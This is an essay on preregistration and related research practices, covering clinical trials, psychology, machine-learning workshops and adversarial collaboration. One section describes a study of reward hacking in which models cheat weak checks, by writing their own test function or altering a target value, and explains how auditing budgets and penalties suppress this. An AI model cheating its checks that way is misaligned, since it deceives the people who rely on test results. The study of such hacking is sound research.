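*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence from medicine. It covers 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

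The secondary outcomes of the 25 later trials support the idea that registration made the difference. Twelve of these trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56%) could have reported success, depending on how many of the 2 trials that did succeed are among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000.

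But registration and date coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin tested several candidates. A benefit is harder to show against a rival drug than against a placebo, but the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% and 60%). Publication bias is also an unlikely explanation, because nearly all trials of this size are published. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, or that closer NHLBI involvement had changed how investigators designed trials. They state that their data cannot establish causation.

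The primary outcomes changed too. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Drugs can often change such measures without preventing deaths or heart attacks. This change in outcomes does not seem to explain the whole drop in the share of trials finding a benefit. Among the remaining trials, which mostly counted deaths and serious illness, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

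Registration also came too late to shape the original design of many of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. For many of these trials, registration could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes late in the trial.

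Other medical comparisons give mixed results. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, review four, including Kaplan and Irvin's. One found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, while two others found larger effects in unregistered trials. Kaplan and Irvin's 8% success rate is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* identified 120 of these across medicine, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration may therefore produce a smaller drop elsewhere than the one Kaplan and Irvin found.

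### Positive results in psychology

In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers, checking whether the results supported each paper's first hypothesis. They did in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious on its own. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a calculation about sports science, where earlier work had found a rate above 80%. Researchers commonly aim for 80% statistical power, meaning a study would detect a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time. Even if every hypothesis were true, about 20% of such studies should miss the effect. Such studies would produce a rate of 44% if about half the hypotheses were true and the false ones produced positive results 5% of the time (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44). The comparison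 is only approximate, because an earlier version of the 2021 study, *Positive result rates in psychology*, counted partial support as positive.

The gap between the two formats has several possible causes. Researchers who expect a null result have good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. They may also use registered reports to test riskier hypotheses or repeat doubtful experiments, and careful researchers may prefer the format. The sampling also differed, since the ordinary papers came from a search for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and the registered reports came from an existing list. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out that the comparison cannot separate less selective publication from fewer false positives within studies.

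O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, reduced some of these differences by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports still had fewer supported hypotheses. In a smaller sample of 12 papers of each type, O'Mahony found signs of HARKing only in the ordinary papers. Matching cannot remove differences in researchers' reasons for choosing a format, and O'Mahony leaves open whether the format caused the results.

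Available ratings suggest that lower study quality does not explain the low rate of positive results in registered reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. They gave the registered reports much higher marks for rigour and about the same marks for novelty and creativity.

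### Does the time stamp matter, or the review?

Most early comparisons in psychology mixed registered reports with plain preregistrations. *Preregistration in practice* describes two of them, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, which both found fewer positive results in preregistered work. The paper then compared plain preregistrations with other papers and, according to Wiseman and Watt, found no significant difference.

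Wiseman and Watt later studied the registry of the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh, which has accepted plans for experiments on psychic ability since 2012. Its administrators review every confirmatory plan and have asked for revisions to almost all of them, and researchers cannot withdraw a plan once testing begins. Registered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 for unregistered experiments from the same journals.

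Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists believe there is no effect to find. If they are right, about 5% of the hypotheses should succeed by chance. The unregistered experiments succeeded at about nine times that rate, and the registered ones at about three times. Flaws that a registered plan would not reveal, such as accidental clues to the participants, could account for some of the remaining excess. Missing results could account for more, since eight of the 53 confirmatory studies had yet to report and five had stopped early. The researchers did not assign studies to the registry at random, their analysis was exploratory, and Watt co-founded the registry.

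Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. The preregistered articles reported full support for their hypotheses somewhat less often than the others, a difference the researchers call negligible.

| Comparison | Positive results with a registered plan | Positive results without one | Did anyone review the plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Excess of Positive Results* | 44% | 96% | Yes |
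| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Some |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Some |
| *Preregistration in practice* | about 68% | about 68% | No |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Bennett and colleagues | 45.5% | 56.7% | Not recorded |

The rows measure slightly different things, since some count the first hypothesis in a paper and others count every hypothesis. Even so, the gap is largest where someone reviewed the plans, and there is no gap where nobody did. Wiseman and Watt suggest that review catches vague plans, and that it is harder to withdraw a registered report quietly than to abandon an entry in a registry. Six comparisons across different fields only weakly support that explanation, but they give little reason to expect much from time-stamping a plan without review.

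### Plans that researchers did not follow

A plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre and colleagues did so for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. Even counting disclosed changes as correct, the team found that the 67 trials correctly reported only 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. The trials also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

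The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, while editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results. Registration made the discrepancies detectable, but checking each trial took the team between one and seven hours, and few readers will spend that long.

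Claesen and colleagues found similar problems in psychology. They examined the first articles to carry a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017, which had 38 plans. They excluded 11 plans, four because it was unclear which document was final and seven because they lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plan completely, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. These deviations most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies), both of which can change a result. Nobody had reviewed the plans, and Claesen and colleagues did not measure whether the deviations made the results more favourable.

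These early adopters may have been learning how to write a plan, but recent work shows little sign of improvement. In the sports science sample, 134 preregistered articles stated a hypothesis, and for 93 of them (69%) the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one. This may help explain why preregistration made so little difference there. Bennett and colleagues predicted in their own preregistration that 15 to 25% of articles would be preregistered. The figure was 10%, and they reported the failed prediction along with their deviations from the plan.

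The most embarrassing case involved advocates of these reforms. *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported on four laboratories that had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using large samples, preregistration and close copies of the original procedures. The paper presented the high replication rate as grounds for confidence in such methods. Bak-Coleman and Devezer challenged it, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months.

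*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the journal's reasons for the retraction. The authors had misstated the hypotheses and predictions that the overall project was designed to test. They had also claimed to have preregistered the project's analyses, when no preregistration covered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the retracted paper's title. The retraction removes one of the most prominent pieces of evidence for preregistration, but it does not show that preregistration fails or that the 16 findings were false. Even without these faults, the project could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because the laboratories adopted several practices at once.

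The case also shows that a preregistration can cover one part of a project but not another. In a comparison of training methods, researchers could register every training run and still choose the main outcome measure afterwards.

### Can a plan make up for a weak theory?

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues make the more basic objection that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its model matches the theory under test. If the theory is too vague to imply a particular model, fixing the analysis in advance does not make the test more informative. They also doubt that writing a plan leads researchers to better theories. In a follow-up, *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi explain that they had called preregistration "redundant" because its presence does not distinguish good science from bad.

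Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling specified a curve that later data could have contradicted. Registration would have proved the date of the prediction but would not have made the test more demanding. The claim that ensembles reduce overoptimization is much looser. It doesn't specify how to combine the scores, how many answers to sample or where the preference labels come from. Researchers would have to settle these details to register a plan, but a result under arbitrary settings would be weak evidence about ensembles in general.

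Supporters of preregistration defend a narrower benefit in a 2019 article, *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*. They argue that a plan reduces flexibility that researchers may not notice in their own work and helps readers judge how much confidence a result deserves. They accept that planning takes practice and that authors need judgement when events force them to change the plan. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet uses behavioural research in policy. Its reply to Szollosi and colleagues defends preregistration but concedes that applied work is only as good as the theories behind it.

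The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and their practical dispute is about priorities. Preregistration cannot repair a theory, and researchers who have a good theory can still report only the favourable results. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020) observe in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* that recent reforms made psychologists realize they may not be ready to test hypotheses. On that view, many studies should stay exploratory until someone can state a prediction worth registering. An abstract for a 2025 meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS, 2025) suggests that preregistration could also help good theories gain recognition, because few people have the time and skill to judge a theory directly but anyone can recognize a correct prediction.

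The objection is weaker when the question is practical. A developer does not need a full theory of reward models to find out which of two mitigations gives the higher gold reward under stated conditions, but does need a theory to extend the answer to other models or kinds of data.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

Researchers can also report all the defensible analyses instead of committing to one. In a multiverse analysis, they list the reasonable options at each step, run every combination and publish all the results. A specification curve orders these results by effect size, so readers can see which choices raise or lower the estimate.

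Suppose a team has trained policies with two mitigations and saved checkpoints throughout. It could score the final checkpoint, the best checkpoint, or checkpoints at equal KL divergence, using either of two judges, with or without a correction for length. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses of the same training runs. If one mitigation wins in all twelve, these choices do not affect the ranking. If it wins in only seven, the team can look for the choice that reverses the result. A lucky training run would affect all twelve analyses, so they are not independent confirmations.

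This method suits disputes where researchers accept the same data but disagree about how to analyse it. Someone must still decide which options are reasonable, and a researcher could fill the list with options that favour one side. Preregistering the list would prevent that. Compute also limits the method. Rescoring saved checkpoints takes little compute, but changing the training algorithm or preference dataset requires new training runs, and covering all 4,096 versions of a comparison would take thousands of them. Researchers can therefore try many options for scoring and analysis, but they have to settle most choices about training before they start.

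## How preregistration has worked in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have occasionally tried committing to such choices in advance. Between 2019 and 2021, a group of computer vision researchers organized three workshops at which reviewers accepted papers before the authors had any results. More recently, some researchers have logged their plans and predictions before starting their training runs.

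### Three workshops

The first workshop took place at ICCV, a major computer vision conference. In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) argued that reviewers give too much weight to benchmark scores. Reviewers may reject a good idea because it doesn't yet beat the best published score. Authors may add unrelated improvements to raise their scores, which makes it hard to tell what the main idea contributed. The organizers therefore asked for proposals without experiments. Proposals were due by 20 July, and accepted authors had eleven weeks, from 10 August to 26 October, to run their experiments. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, an index of the field's publications, lists seven papers from the workshop.

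A larger pilot followed in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. As Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) explain in *The pre-registration experiment*, reviewers had no numerical results to compare, so they had to consider whether theory or earlier evidence made an idea plausible and whether the proposed experiments would test it well. The organizers also hoped to publish more negative results so that other groups would not waste time repeating failures.

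The workshop returned in 2021 with the same two phases:

1. Authors sent in a proposal of up to five pages by 19 September. Reviewers had a week to read it, authors had a week to respond, and decisions came on 22 October.
2. Accepted authors presented their proposals at the workshop in December and had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper with results. Reviewers then checked that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the experiments they had proposed.

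This resembles a registered report in psychology, but the documents are shorter and the final check is looser. "Good faith" allows changes that would need a journal editor's approval in a registered report.

The 2020 workshop led to 23 papers with results, published in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Their topics include object detection, video generation, federated learning and Atari games. None has reward models in its title. At least one project that the organizers had picked for a talk, a study of antagonistic agents in Markov games, is missing from the volume.

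In 2021 the organizers accepted ten proposals, but only three results papers appeared, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest. A promise of publication removes one reason to abandon a study with disappointing results, but someone still has to fund the experiments and write them up, and the teams may not have thought a workshop paper was worth it.

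The seven missing papers bring back the problem the format was supposed to solve, because readers can't tell how often the hypotheses were supported. If the three finished papers had all supported their hypotheses, the share of supported hypotheses among all ten proposals could be anything from 30% to 100%. Readers can at least see that seven papers are missing, because the titles of the accepted proposals are public.

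It is also hard to say whether the workshops produced more negative results than usual. The organizers began the 2021 meeting with a summary of positive and negative results from earlier years, but the written abstract has no figures (NeurIPS, *Opening remarks*, 2021). *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes the 2020 edition as a successful pilot and mentions several requests to repeat it. That shows that some researchers liked the format, but not that their findings were more reliable. Nobody compared the papers with similar ones that had gone through ordinary review.

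The 2021 workshop seems to have been the last in the series. In 2026, NeurIPS invited papers that reproduce or replicate published claims, including ones that simply confirm an earlier result. Replications can correct a claim after publication, whereas the workshops let reviewers improve an experiment before anyone ran it.

### A form for predictive modelling

Psychologists' registration forms cover hypotheses, sampling plans and statistical tests. In much of machine learning, researchers instead want to find out how well a model predicts new data, and they expect to try many models on the way. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a form for this kind of work in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*.

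The usual safeguard is a held-out test set, which researchers should use only once, after choosing between models on a separate validation set. Reusing it inflates the result. Suppose five versions of a model would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score will typically be off by about 1.4 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the five scores will on average be 1.7 points too high. Versions tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how large it is.

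Researchers can also mislead themselves without touching the test set. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will repost something on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains about 35% of the variance. Someone who tries both during development could publish the more impressive result and forget the other.

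Their form therefore has two parts. Researchers complete part A before any training, stating the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, how they will construct the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success, and the baselines. They may look at the data first, for instance to find missing values, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. They then train and compare as many models as they like. After choosing one, they complete part B before opening the test set, reporting the final method, the seeds, the hyperparameters, the computational budget, whether anyone has already accessed the test data, and what has changed since part A.

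This division would suit a comparison of mitigations, because finding the right KL coefficient for a new setup requires trying several. A team could fix the models, the judge and the primary outcome in part A, tune each mitigation on validation prompts, and record the chosen settings in part B before running the final comparison.

Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students at Northwestern University, all with experience in predictive modelling. Each had 90 minutes to predict depression in American teenagers from a 2016 survey, using 24 questions about behaviour such as sleep and television. The students had to pick one of 12 possible outcome questions. The researchers had given them the data beforehand with the outcome columns shuffled, so that they could not hunt for strong correlations before the session.

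Several students found part A harder than it looked. They listed options where the form required a decision, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to one. One student considered registering both classification and regression. Another planned to replace missing values with the mean and decided during training that the mode would be better, but kept the mean because it was registered. This shows a drawback of registration, since the student may have been right about the mode. Part B has a field for such changes.

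The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that reused the test data, such as shrinking the network or trying other hyperparameters and testing again. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the registration as they went, although they had just spent more than an hour using a form meant to prevent this.

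Five of the six students saw clear value in the procedure. But the study had no comparison group, the students only described what they would do, and two of the paper's authors were watching, so it can't show how often researchers reuse test data or whether the form would stop them. In a 2023 blog post, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, one of the paper's authors is "cautiously optimistic" that the procedure would help with a few specific problems.

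### Objections from language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have also debated preregistration. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for it, drafts registration questions for several kinds of study, and recommends registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responds with a dialogue that raises several concerns. The experience described above helps with some of them.

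Researchers may form hypotheses after seeing results and then register them. This is easier in machine learning than in medicine, because a training run may take hours where a clinical trial takes years, and nobody else needs to know about it. When answering Hofman and colleagues' question about earlier access to the test data, a researcher hiding such a run would have to lie rather than just not mention it. Some people will be less willing to do that, but the question gives no way to detect the run if they do lie.

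Another concern is that registration may push the field toward confirming hypotheses at the expense of exploring. That risk depends largely on how much of a project the plan covers. A form like Hofman and colleagues' specifies only the problem and the final test in advance and leaves model development open.

Søgaard and colleagues also mention flag-planting, where someone publishes a plan to claim an idea and others then stay away from it. OSF and AsPredicted remove most of the incentive by letting researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to release it, but this also makes a plan easier to abandon quietly. The workshops' accepted proposals were public, which allows flag-planting but also lets anyone see which proposals never led to a results paper.

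The last worry is that researchers will take fewer risks if they have to announce what they expect. Plain preregistration may well have this effect, since it puts a failed prediction on record without guaranteeing publication. Accepting papers before the results are known should encourage risk-taking, but the workshops were too small to show whether it did.

Comparing several mitigations also raises the question of what a plan adds to the data. Suppose a researcher compares four regularization techniques with ordinary training and finds that only the third one helps, with a p-value of 0.04. A colleague tests only the third and gets the same data for it, so they both have the same evidence about that technique. But if none of the techniques works and the comparisons are independent, the researcher had a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false positive at the 5% level, while the colleague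 had a 5% chance.

The disagreement mostly goes away if the researcher reports all four results. Readers can then apply a stricter threshold, for example 5% divided by four, or 1.25%, which the third technique would fail. They can't do this if the researcher reports only the third. So a plan for comparing mitigations needs to name every comparison the team will run, so that readers can notice if one is missing, but it doesn't need to predict which mitigation will work best.

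### Predicting which training runs will hack

The most relevant example for mitigations is *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a study of reward hacking from October 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with an automatic check they could cheat and a stronger check that caught the cheating. The weak check acts as the proxy reward and the strong check as the gold reward, although neither is a learned model.

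They used two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems and can pass by writing its own run_tests() function, the same loophole as in *Steering RL Training*. The second task is Countdown-Code, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. All runs lasted 40 training steps and began from a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers.

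In practice, a strong check may take too many resources to run on every answer. Li and colleagues therefore let each method apply the strong check to only some of the answers that had passed the weak check, about a third in the programming task. They wanted to know which answers to check and what reward to give an answer that turns out to be a hack.

Giving a caught hack the same reward as an honest failure can fail to discourage hacking, because GRPO only looks at how an answer's reward compares with the others in its group. In the programming task, a pass gets 3.5 points and an ordinary failure gets 0.5. In a group of 16 answers with 4 undetected hacks and 12 failures, the average is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 points above it and training makes hacks more likely. If all four hacks are caught and get 0.5, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If they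 get −2.5 instead, the average drops to −0.25 and each hack is 2.25 points below it, so training discourages hacks as strongly as it encouraged them when they were undetected.

Li and colleagues also worked out where a check has the most effect. When all the passing answers in a group of 16 are hacks, each hack's advantage (its distance from the group's average, divided by the spread) is 3.75 if there is one hack, 0.97 if there are 8, and 0.25 if there are 15. Their method therefore checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing answers, until the budget runs out. I will call this low-pass auditing.

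Before a run began, Li and colleagues predicted whether training would suppress hacking. They had the starting model answer about 1,000 prompts, applied the auditing method, and added up the advantages of all the hacks. If the total was negative, the first update would on balance discourage hacking, so they predicted that training would suppress it. If the total was positive, they predicted that hacking would persist. They counted hacking as suppressed if it made up less than 2% of answers in the last ten steps, and as persistent if it made up 10% or more. For 16 runs, they recorded the prediction in a dated log before the run began.

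| Method and task | Runs | Prediction | Hacking in the last ten steps | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups checked in random order, Countdown-Code | 1 | Persists | 50.1% | 1 |
| Low-pass, 10% budget, programming | 2 | Persists | 40.2%, 45.0% | 2 |
| Low-pass, 10% budget, heavier penalty, programming | 1 | Persists | 7.9% | 0 |
| Low-pass, 20% budget, programming | 2 | Suppressed | 0.1%, 0.3% | 2 |
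| Low-pass, 10% budget, corrections multiplied by 3.1, programming | 1 | Suppressed | 0.04% | 1 |
| Low-pass, lighter penalty, programming | 1 | Suppressed | Under 2% | 1 |
| Scaled correction, programming | 3 | Suppressed | 3.4% in one run, under 2% in two | 2 |
| Scaled correction, 10% budget, programming | 1 | Suppressed | 0.8% | 1 |
| Scaled correction, Countdown-Code | 3 | Suppressed | 2.19% in one run, under 2% in two | 2 |
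| Scaled correction, more checks on low-pass groups, Countdown-Code | 1 | Suppressed | 0.3% | 1 |

(The scaled correction checks a random selection of groups and enlarges each correction to make up for the groups it skipped.)

Thirteen predictions held. The other three failed, each with a result between the two thresholds. Without a written threshold, a researcher might have been tempted to count 2.19% as a success.

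Thirteen out of 16 is less impressive than it sounds, though. Twelve of the predictions were that hacking would be suppressed, and ten of those were right, so someone who predicted suppression every time would have scored ten. The calculation added three correct predictions, two of which were that the researchers' own method would fail on a small budget. Several runs differ only in their seed, so they are not 16 separate tests of the theory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their predictions with a simple baseline.

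They also applied the rule to 23 other runs without first committing to a prediction, and it matched 20 of them. The total of 33 out of 39 therefore combines confirmatory and exploratory results, and the abstract gives both numbers.

The log also fixed the methods, the primary measure and the decision rule for each comparison. In the main programming comparison, low-pass auditing brought hacking close to zero in all three seeds. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left hacking at 36 to 52%, a large enough difference to be convincing even with three seeds.

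Registered follow-up runs also helped explain a result. In Countdown-Code, the scaled correction reduced hacking but left the model 8.0 to 11.5 points less accurate on new problems than low-pass auditing did. The scaled correction is designed to produce, on average, the same update as checking every answer, so that update might have caused the loss. Li and colleagues tested this by checking every answer. Accuracy came within about two points of low-pass auditing in all three seeds, so the update was not the cause. When they kept the scaled correction but checked low-pass groups more often, accuracy rose by 6.8 points in the one seed they ran. They concluded that the loss comes from noise in the correction and from how the method distributes its checks.

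### Failed predictions and second attempts

The log was most useful where the theory failed. Li and colleagues designed a more flexible rule that could check just part of a group. In simulations it made the total advantage of the hacks even more negative, and they registered a pilot to test the simulations' predictions. The predictions were wrong. Hacking ended at 47.8% with the flexible rule and 31.3% with low-pass auditing, even though the total stayed more negative with the flexible rule throughout. The sign of the total often predicts whether a method will work, but its size doesn't show which of two methods is better. A paper that left out the pilot could easily have suggested that the method with the more negative total is better.

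A second failure came when Li and colleagues continued training the run in the table with the heavier penalty, using separate thresholds. The calculation implied that hacking would stay below 10%, but it rose to 40.5%. They report this result but do not count it among the 16 because they had registered it separately. Including it would make the score 13 out of 17.

They also ran one comparison twice, to test whether it is better to check whole groups or individual answers when a caught hack gets a reward of zero. In the first run, the differences in hacking across three seeds were −4.2, −0.4 and +3.0 points, too noisy to settle the question. They then registered a new version with twice as many prompts per step and a fixed number of audited groups. The differences were +1.1, +0.1 and +2.4 points, which could still be chance (p = 0.21).

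Registering a better version of a noisy experiment is sensible, but a second independent attempt nearly doubles the risk of a false positive. Li and colleagues published both sets of results, so readers can account for this added risk. Researchers planning a comparison could also state in advance when they may repeat an experiment and how they will combine the results.

Preregistration doesn't help researchers find problems that their registered measures miss, though it doesn't prevent them from finding these either. Li and colleagues had decided to judge methods by hacking and correctness during training. Some methods also made answers much longer, and the model ran out of space before finishing them. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at answer lengths and at new test problems.

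These results all come from two tasks, small models and 40 training steps. Each run took about two hours on one GPU, which makes the experiments easy to repeat but would also let a less scrupulous team do a run first and register the prediction afterwards.

### A plan with seven amendments

Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, studied an unrelated problem but published an unusually complete history of the plan. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens, and many models split Nepali into far more of them than English. Llama-3 uses 2.58 times as many tokens for a Nepali text as for its English translation, and Qwen3 uses 4.42 times as many. Chaudhary tested a way to repair this by giving two small models further training with the original tokenizer, a standard extension of it, or the repaired version. The main hypothesis was that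 the repaired version would predict Nepali text as well as both of the others, to within 0.01 bits per byte.

Chaudhary saved the first plan on 4 October 2026 at 17:59. A literature check then showed that another group had published most of the planned findings five weeks earlier, so Chaudhary saved a second plan, for a different study, at 18:16. The change was reasonable because no training had started and there were no results to react to. However, one hypothesis in the new plan concerned token counts that Chaudhary had already measured, and the paper rightly reports it as a measurement rather than a successful prediction.

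By the morning of 6 October, the plan had been amended seven times. The first amendment came before any trained model had been evaluated and mostly reduced costs. It cut the Nepali and English training text from 3 gigabytes each to 1, replaced one model with a smaller one, dropped a search for the best learning rate, and reduced the number of seeds from two to one. Later amendments restored second seeds and added another learning rate.

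Chaudhary made the second amendment after some results were in, adding a label for cases where the repaired version was clearly worse. The original rules allowed only "better", "non-inferior" or "no detectable difference". The change worked against the repaired version, so it is hard to suspect an ulterior motive, but a reviewer would probably have noticed the missing label before the first run.

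The third amendment shows that following a plan exactly can give the wrong answer. The registered scoring put a start-of-text marker before every passage, but the Llama models had mistakenly been trained without it. Scored as planned, the repaired version was only 0.006 bits per byte behind the standard extension, which counted as non-inferior. Chaudhary suspected that the marker was distorting the scores, registered a rerun that included it in training, and found a gap of 0.026, which made the repaired version clearly worse. Deviating from the original plan made the result more accurate and less favourable to the author's own method.

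The main hypothesis failed in any case, since the original tokenizer gave the best Nepali predictions with both models. A later amendment added a comparison in which the repaired version got as many training steps as the standard extension, which meant showing it some of the text twice. The repaired version came out ahead of the standard extension by 0.010 with Qwen, but was still behind by 0.012 with Llama. Someone who saw only the Qwen comparison would think the repair had succeeded. The dated amendments show that Chaudhary added the comparison after the main test had failed.

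Readers can trust that history only if they can trust its dates. Chaudhary points out that the plans are in the author's own repository and have no outside time stamp. Li and colleagues likewise describe a log under version control and mention no outside registry. Whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history, including the dates. Depositing each version with a service such as OSF would solve this with little effort. A fast project could not safely skip any versions. Chaudhary's first plan and last amendment, for example, are less than 38 hours apart, and several sets of results arrived in between.

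## Adversarial collaboration between rival researchers

A dated plan can show that a team did not change its test after seeing the results, but not that the test was fair. A rival may still object to the baseline, the judge or the length of training. In an adversarial collaboration, the rival helps write the plan.

### How it differs from other forms of criticism

In an independent replication, a second team repeats a study, usually without the original authors. If the result differs, the original authors can blame some change in the procedure. That objection is harder to make in an adversarial collaboration because they have already accepted the procedure.

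Researchers who disagree in print usually exchange critiques, replies and rejoinders. Each side chooses which evidence to discuss, and neither has to collect new data or say what result would count against its position. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, contrast this with collaborations where participants try to define results that would lower their confidence in their own theories.

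Red teaming is also adversarial, but its aim is to find ways a system fails, and a red team succeeds if it finds one serious failure. The team doesn't need a rival method or theory of its own, so its findings may not help anyone choose between two methods.

### The steps

Most collaborations that test a claim by experiment follow roughly these steps:

1. **Agree on the disputed claim.** Both sides define their terms and write down exactly where they disagree.
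2. **Find a test on which their predictions differ.** They settle the design and the measurements before anyone sees results.
3. **Write down the predictions.** Each side states what it expects, how confident it is, and which results would change its mind.
4. **Appoint a neutral party.** Someone whom both sides trust runs the test or settles disputes about it.
5. **Publish together, whatever the result.** Each side can add its own comments if they still disagree about what the result means.

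Defining terms can sometimes settle most of a dispute. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 teams of opponents that a neuroscience conference brought together. Some teams found that they had been using a word such as "generalization" in different ways, and they had little left to disagree about once they defined it. Other teams still disagreed but had a more precise question to work on. Online discussions over several months helped more than a single long workshop, because participants had time to think between meetings.

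*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) includes accounts from three people who had served as neutral arbiters. They had paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads and reminded busy people of deadlines. One had analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, so that she could not favour either side. In a comparison of training methods, the arbiter could also keep the gold reward model and the test prompts private until both sides had submitted their final settings, which would prevent either side from tuning its method to the final test.

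### Disputes over goals, judgement and income

McQueen and Müller trace the first explicit adversarial collaboration to Latham, Erez and Locke (1988). Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had both studied whether people work harder toward a goal if they help to set it. Erez found that participation mattered, while Latham found that assigned goals worked just as well. With Edwin Locke as the third party, they compared their procedures and ran new experiments together. Much of the conflict arose because Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly, whereas Latham's had explained the reasons for them. When people got an explanation, assigned goals worked about as well as goals they had helped to set.

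Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested a disagreement about a common error in judging probability. People often judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though the first can't be more likely than the second. Ralph Hertwig argued that this error disappears when people are asked about frequencies in unambiguous words (how many of 100 such women are bank tellers?). Daniel Kahneman disagreed. The two ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but still disagreed about what the results meant.

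Kahneman and Mellers worked together again on whether money makes people happier. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data, about 1.7 million smartphone reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Both sides agreed that these data measured happiness better than the yes-or-no survey questions from 2010. The three researchers suspected that happiness levels off only among unhappy people, so they looked at the trend separately at different points of the happiness distribution.

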